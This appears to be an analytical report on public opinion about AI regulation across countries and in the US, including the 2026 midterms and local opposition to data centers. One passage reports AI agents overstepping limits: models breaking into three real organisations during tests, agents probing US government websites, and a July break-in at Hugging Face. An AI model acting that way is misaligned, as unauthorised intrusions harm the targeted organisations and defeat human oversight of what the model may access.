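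Pew did not survey China, but its interviews in Indonesia suggest caution in reading Ipsos's results on excitement about AI. Only 14 percent of Indonesians were mainly excited, and more than twice as many were mainly concerned. About half were equally excited and concerned, so they could truthfully tell Ipsos that AI excites them.

Some of the optimism may come from a habit of agreeing with the statements in a poll, which is more common in some countries than in others. In an Ipsos poll described in the World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023), an average of 27 percent across 34 countries thought a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world in 2023. The figure was much higher in India, Indonesia and China. People there may be both more hopeful and more fearful, but a readiness to agree would produce the same pattern. Pew avoids this problem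 by making people choose between excitement and concern, and it finds less optimism.

Economic growth is another possible explanation, though it doesn't fit every country. Ipsos notes that people tend to be most excited about AI in countries where they most expect it to help the economy, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Chinese and Indian respondents cared less about safety because they want growth. People whose incomes rose as new technology arrived have some reason to expect that to continue. But Brazil is also an emerging economy, and nearly half of Brazilians are mainly concerned, while Japan and South Korea are rich and much less worried.

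Trust in government better matches the differences between the most and least concerned countries. In Pew's survey, 89 percent of Indians and 72 percent of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans and 22 percent of Greeks. But in Indonesia, trust was 74 percent and concern was about average. Only 46 percent of Indians had heard of AI, so at least a third of Indians must trust their government to regulate something they did not say they had heard of. As in the United States, the answers evidently depend on what people think of their government in general. Poushter and colleagues also found that people enthusiastic about AI are more likely to trust their country to regulate it, though either attitude could influence the other.

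People in China may be careful about what they tell pollsters. Political scientists can test for this with a list experiment, in which they show one random group a list of harmless statements and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit that they do. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in 2024 that more than 90 percent of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did in list experiments.

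AI is a less dangerous topic than the party, so the distortion is probably smaller. But the Chinese government promotes AI as a national priority, and a cautious person would say that AI is beneficial and that the government should write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment partly protects respondents, because no single choice reveals what they think of the authorities. Their question about whether AI requires regulation lacks that protection. A list experiment about AI itself would be a better test.

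### Worried countries don't reliably pass stricter laws

South Korea had the least worried public in Pew's survey, but it was one of the first countries to pass a general law on AI. The National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies must label AI-generated content, and developers of the largest models must assess and reduce their risks. The law is broad but mild, with fines of at most 30 million won (about $20,000) and a grace period before the government imposes any. The US Congress has passed less than this, although Americans are far more worried about AI.

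Australians were about as concerned as Americans. In December 2025 their government dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and decided to rely mostly on existing laws.

The European Union's AI Act is the strictest law, but it covers both Germany, where 29 percent were mainly concerned about AI, and Greece, where 47 percent were. Nine of the 25 countries in Pew's survey are EU members, which leaves too few separate legal systems for a correlation between concern and strictness to mean much. Italians were worried, and Italy added a national AI law in 2025. But Italians were also among the least keen on an independent AI authority, while Britons were the keenest and still have no AI law.

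A strict law might also reassure people, which would hide any link between worry and regulation. South Korea is a poor example of this, because only 21 percent of its adults had heard a lot about AI, and even fewer can have known about a law that was a few months old. Even with the AI Act, some Europeans doubt that the EU can regulate AI well. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China, but Greeks and Italians were among the EU citizens who trusted it least.

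Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the EU's approach comes closest to what their respondents wanted and that the American approach is the furthest away, even from what Americans wanted. The worry that followed ChatGPT can't explain the match in Europe, because the Commission proposed its law in 2021.

Greater worry does not seem to increase a country's support for regulation. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, attitudes to regulation stayed stable while worry rose. Many people already wanted rules before they became worried. In the full survey of 47 countries, 70 percent thought AI regulation was necessary, and only 43 percent thought existing laws were adequate.

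## Why did public concern take so long to become political pressure?

Americans, like people in many other countries, wanted rules for AI before they became more worried about it. A large majority already wanted them in 2017, but by late 2026 Congress had still passed no law on frontier models. Part of the explanation is that very few people named AI when asked what decided their vote. Politicians began to feel pressure in 2026, but mainly from anger about data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems.

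### Most people want more regulation

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that in February and March 2026, 65 percent of adult citizens said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 percent said about the right amount and 8 percent said too much. Even among those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43 percent said the government had done too little, compared with 83 percent of those who expected a very negative effect.

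Majorities of Democrats (77 percent), independents (72 percent) and Republicans (53 percent) said "too little". The Republican majority is the least certain. The margin of error was 3.5 points for all 1,330 respondents, but if two-fifths of them were Republicans, it was about 5.5 points for that group (3.5 ÷ √0.4), so the true share could be slightly under half.

In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation. Forty percent said extremely urgent and 37 percent said very urgent. Voters also prioritized protecting the public interest over promoting innovation by 80 to 19 percent, and Republicans were nearly as likely to do so as Democrats.

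Neither poll had a sponsor with an obvious stake in the answer. The Annenberg center belongs to the University of Pennsylvania and hired the survey firm SSRS to do the interviews. Fox employs both a Democratic and a Republican polling firm, so either can object to a question slanted towards the other's party. But Fox's question about priorities is easy to answer, because it leaves out the downsides of protecting the public. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, where people chose between specific proposals, only about 61 percent preferred safety to innovation.

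### What would people give up?

Opponents of regulation most often warn that it would let China take the lead. In April 2026, Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off. A majority still preferred stricter rules (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Support was weaker among Republicans, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm got a similar result in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally.

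Swartz, who works for Change Research, names no outside client for the poll, and his article advertises a subscription to the firm's data. Given the firm's usual clients, the result would be more convincing if a pollster from the other political side confirmed it. Still, the firm's 2025 survey also found a majority in favour of keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress, which suggests that respondents chose the rules despite taking the competition seriously.

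Falling behind China is also a drawback that few voters would notice in their own lives. A harder test would be to ask people about a personal drawback, such as a delay in a new medical treatment. Many would see that as a loss, since 57 percent of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to be good for medical research, far more than expected it to help the economy. Polls that include such a drawback are hard to find.

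People also disagree about how to regulate AI. Voters in Fox's poll split 51 to 49 percent on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act on its own. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act alone. Annenberg's respondents were almost as divided over who should take the lead, with 52 percent choosing the federal government over the states. A member of Congress can therefore agree with most voters that the government should do more and still find that any particular bill divides those voters.

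### Rating an issue is different from choosing it

A voter can rate ten problems as urgent but has only one vote for Congress. Poll questions that let people rate each issue separately therefore measure how many care about an issue at all, while questions that make them choose one issue measure how many care about it most. Legislators have more reason to worry about the second, smaller group, because its members might vote against them over that issue.

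Gun control is the best-known American example. In early 2013, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks on all gun buyers. That April, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School, a bill to extend the checks won a 54 to 46 majority in the Senate but failed because it needed 60 votes. Opponents among the public were far fewer, but they were more likely than supporters to donate, phone their senators and base their vote on guns alone.

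AI has ranked low whenever people had to pick the issue that mattered most. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in 2023 and 2024 around 1 percent or fewer named advancing technology of any kind. After the November elections, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a Newsweek discussion that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

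| Poll | What people had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May 2026 | Rate how urgent AI regulation is | 77% extremely or very urgent |
| Gallup, 2023 and 2024 | Name the most important problem | About 1% or less |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Choose two top issues | 6% |
| Cygnal, November 2026 | Choose what drove their vote | 1% |

These figures do not form a trend, because the questions differ and people who can name two issues are more likely to mention AI than people who can name only one. A Republican pollster might also prefer to play down an issue that hurt his party. But Buchanan also reported that when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after winning, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

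A rough calculation shows that legislators risked little by ignoring public concern about AI. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House race and 1 percent of them choose a candidate based on AI policy. If those 3,000 people would otherwise have split evenly, and four in five now vote for the candidate who wants stricter rules, that candidate gains a net 1,800 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. Very few races are that close. The gain also disappears if both candidates take the same position on AI, and super PACs may spend against any candidate who calls for stricter rules.

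### Young people worry more but count for less at the polls

Among the age groups that Pew reports, concern about AI has risen most since 2023 in adults under 30. They make up about a fifth of adults, but only about one in ten voters in the 2026 midterms was under 30, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). This group therefore had roughly half the weight among voters that it has in a national poll.

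Young voters were also less insistent on a law. In Fox's May poll, 69 percent of voters under 30 called AI regulation urgent, compared with 84 percent of those 65 and over, and 66 percent put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88 percent of the older group. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, even with small subgroups. They may exist because young people use AI tools more and think of rules as limits on those tools. Young people may also fear for their jobs, which rules on safety tests or scams would not protect. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in the Newsweek discussion that young union members in Michigan were afraid for the careers they were just starting. He didn't think anyone had a robust set of answers yet about what policymakers could do for such workers.

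### Neither party owned the issue

Broad agreement between the parties can leave voters with no way to reward or punish any politician, even if it seems to help a bill. A voter who dislikes a senator's record on AI needs an opponent with a different one. Until 2026 few races offered that choice, and both parties contained critics and friends of the industry.

Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than him in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24 percent said "about the same", the largest share for any area. Democrats were 65 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say she would have done better on AI, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works with the center, concludes that either party could gain by convincing the public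 that it has the right approach.

He may be right, but 65 points is still a very large gap. Most people were evidently giving their opinions of Harris and Trump. The AP Voter Poll, a survey of midterm voters in all 50 states, is a clearer sign that neither party owned the issue of AI. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that roughly two in ten voters said neither party was better equipped to handle the economy, health care or immigration, and that an even larger share said so about AI.

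### How a neglected problem reaches the agenda

Political scientists have long studied why governments suddenly take up problems they had ignored for years. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. He called such events "potential" because many change nothing.

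A focusing event, such as a disaster, works mainly by helping people who already wanted change. Opponents of a law usually benefit from public inattention, which a disaster ends for a while. It also gives campaigners a vivid example of what they had been warning about. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade without agreeing on a comprehensive law when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the coast of Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed one within 17 months of the spill.

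John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why the timing is so hard to predict. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government about health and transport policy, and concluded that three things happen more or less separately: people come to see something as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political situation changes through elections or shifts in the national mood. A policy window opens when all three come together and somebody is ready to connect them. It can close quickly, for instance because attention moves on or officials feel they have already dealt with the problem.

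On this account, passing a law takes more than public concern. In 2023 the pause letter and Altman's testimony made AI a recognised problem, but members of Congress had few finished proposals and voters were not pressing them to act. By 2026 Congress had many proposals to draw on, including California and New York laws it could copy.

### The July break-in moved Congress more than the public

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looked like the focusing event that people worried about AI had expected, and more disclosures followed. At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models after its agents probed US government websites.

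The table compares the July break-in with the local disputes over data centers, using Birkland's conditions.

| Condition | July break-in | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | No, developers plan and build them over months or years |
| Rare | Yes | No, many towns faced a proposal |
| Harmful, or a sign of worse to come | Limited damage, but a sign of worse | Noise, water use and electricity bills, some of it feared and some already felt |
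| Concentrated on a place or group | One company and its users | The people who live nearby |
| Known to everyone at once | No, the main facts came out over six weeks | Yes locally, once the plans become public |

The break-in met most of the conditions, but it met the last two only weakly. Most Americans had probably never heard of Hugging Face. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later, and outside investigators published their findings on 26 August, so the news came out in stages. There were also no pictures like those of oil-covered seabirds in 1989.

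Congress still reacted within days. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on shutting down AI systems two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of the company. Not everything that followed resulted from the break-in. The FRONTIER Act, for example, grew out of a draft already circulating in June. But the pattern roughly fits Birkland's theory, which predicts that legislators and campaigners who are already interested will use such an event to push harder.

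Public opinion barely changed after the July break-in, judging by the Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos polls taken before and after it. So the break-in gave legislators no new reason to fear their voters, though it helped to put catastrophe on the agenda in Washington.

### Data centers were close to home

Data centers don't fit Birkland's definition well, but they did far more than the break-in to turn worry about AI into votes. Kingdon's broader theory explains this better, because he found that problems also reach the agenda through steady signs that something is wrong, such as a rising monthly electricity bill.

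Opposition to local data centers grew over about a year. In September 2025, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025), and no exit poll from that November's state elections could show whether the issue had moved votes. By early 2026, Annenberg found 21 percent in favor of new data centers in their area, 49 percent opposed and the rest neutral. In August, University of Massachusetts pollsters found that 65 percent of respondents, and 52 percent of Republicans, opposed data centers in their own communities, as they report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The survey questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the direction is fairly clear.

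On 3 November, voters decided 41 local measures related to data centers, and the side against development won 40. Mills explains that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other projects. Measures are most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so these towns are not typical of the country. But Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in the Newsweek discussion that the places that voted for restrictions did not differ much by party.

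Some politicians changed their positions before the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centers, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only", promised her own moratorium and beat him. A decade of polls on regulating AI had not led to this kind of response.

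Part of the difference is that people can do something about a planned data center. The public notice gives the site, the date of the hearing and the board that will decide, while warnings about losing control of AI seldom include a place, a date or an action for ordinary people to take. A local vote also avoids the Senate's 60-vote rule.

These people may not have been voting about AI itself. When respondents to the Massachusetts poll explained their views in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent mentioned quality-of-life concerns such as noise. A town could have similar objections to a chemical plant. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's effect on the environment had grown over the past year.

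Other evidence links opposition to data centers with worry about AI itself. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were more opposed to having a data center nearby than those who thought it would help society, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). People in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance. When he told them that data centers help run GPS and Netflix, they replied that those already seemed to work fine. Persily thought that objections about bills and water were reasonable, but that wider anxiety about AI also affected how people saw the buildings. But the anxieties these people described were about jobs, privacy and powerful companies, and hardly anyone seems to have opposed a data center because an AI system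 might escape from it.

### One exit poll under several names

News organisations shared much of the work behind the November results, but reported them as if each had run its own survey. SSRS conducted the AP Voter Poll for the Associated Press, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and the media company Versant, so the same number appearing in several of these outlets is not independent confirmation.

News outlets also used different terms for what was very probably the same poll question. Nazzaro and Frazin report from NBC's figures that 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. CBS refers to "AI data centers". In the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026), the Associated Press writes that about a quarter of voters called "AI" crucial. If the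 question was the same, the AP's story counts a voter who was thinking only about an electricity bill as someone who voted on AI.

Fewer voters rated data centers an important issue than the cost of living or government corruption. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says a majority of voters considered data centers a top issue, based on the 56 percent who called them "crucial" or "major". But about nine in ten voters gave one of those answers for the cost of living, and CBS News (2026) reports about the same share for government corruption. More than half called corruption "crucial", and about half said so of high prices, roughly twice as many as for data centers.

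The exit poll also made voters choose one issue. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) reports that the economy came first with 39 percent and democracy second with 33 percent, followed by immigration, health care, foreign policy and crime. AI was not among the six options, so the poll can't show how many voters would have chosen it. Its absence shows only which issues the pollsters expected voters to choose.

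About six in ten voters said AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, according to the Associated Press. Slightly different figures from CNN and NBC do not necessarily conflict with this, because the outlets published early results and revised them as more interviews and votes came in. One AP story describes a survey of about 80,000 voters and another roughly 100,000. CNN's early figure for democracy as the top issue was 32 percent, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), one point below NBC's. Rounding alone can produce a gap of that size. The larger gap with Gallup's 39 percent is probably because Gallup offered a middle answer.

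### Did AI decide the election?

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several commentators partly credited anger about AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centers helped fuel the victories. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who had campaigned against data centers won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia that Republicans had held for years. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican Jon Husted after attacking him over tax breaks for data centers. Republican campaign officials had warned that the issue was an "anchor" around Husted's neck.

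The Massachusetts pollsters make this claim most carefully. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote for a Democrat, even after the pollsters allowed for other differences between voters. They write that Republicans' connections with an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the result. That wording is fair for a correlation, since people who already disliked Trump may also have turned against data centers because he promoted them, and statistical controls can't fully rule this out.

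Climate Power, a group that campaigns for climate policy, published a poll by Hart Research, a Democratic firm, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). The group wants Democrats to keep fighting data centers, so it had good reason to publicise the figure. Voters can also trust one party more on an issue without basing their vote on it.

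CBS's finding that most opponents of data centers voted Democratic is weaker evidence than it sounds. Seventy-six percent of all voters opposed having a data center in their community, and in an election that Democrats won comfortably, a group that large would probably lean Democratic even if nobody had been thinking about data centers. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed having one nearby, and they still predominantly voted Republican.

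Opinions about Trump divided voters much more sharply. About two-thirds of voters said his policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those backed the Democrat in their House race. That works out to 53 percent of all voters, so nearly all the Democratic vote must have come from people who said his policies had hurt the economy. Loyal Democrats would blame Trump for the economy in any year, so this does not prove that prices caused the result. But four in ten voters also said they were using their vote to express opposition to him, and consumer prices had risen 3.7 percent in a year. In Texas, where data centers were a central issue in the governor's race, about two in ten voters said inflation had caused them severe hardship, and three-quarters of them supported the Democrat James Talarico for the Senate.

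CBS News (2026) calls the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", and Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory*, describes a coalition united against him but divided over which issues mattered most. AI probably helped some Democrats, most plausibly in Ohio and Texas, where candidates made data centers a major theme, but it is unlikely to have decided who controls Congress. No one can cleanly separate AI from the cost of living as an issue, because data centers "really defined affordability" for many people, according to Lori Lodes, who runs Climate Power.

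In Kingdon's terms, the election changed the politics of AI regulation when the problem was already recognised and many proposals already existed. A policy window may open when the new Congress meets in January 2027, although most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and a signature from Trump, who says he will not slow AI down. The voluntary accord he signed with AI companies in September could also persuade some legislators that the government has already acted. Legislators who do want to respond to voters could make data center developers pay for their own electricity and water, which is easier than regulating frontier models and would address much of what people complained about without requiring safety tests.
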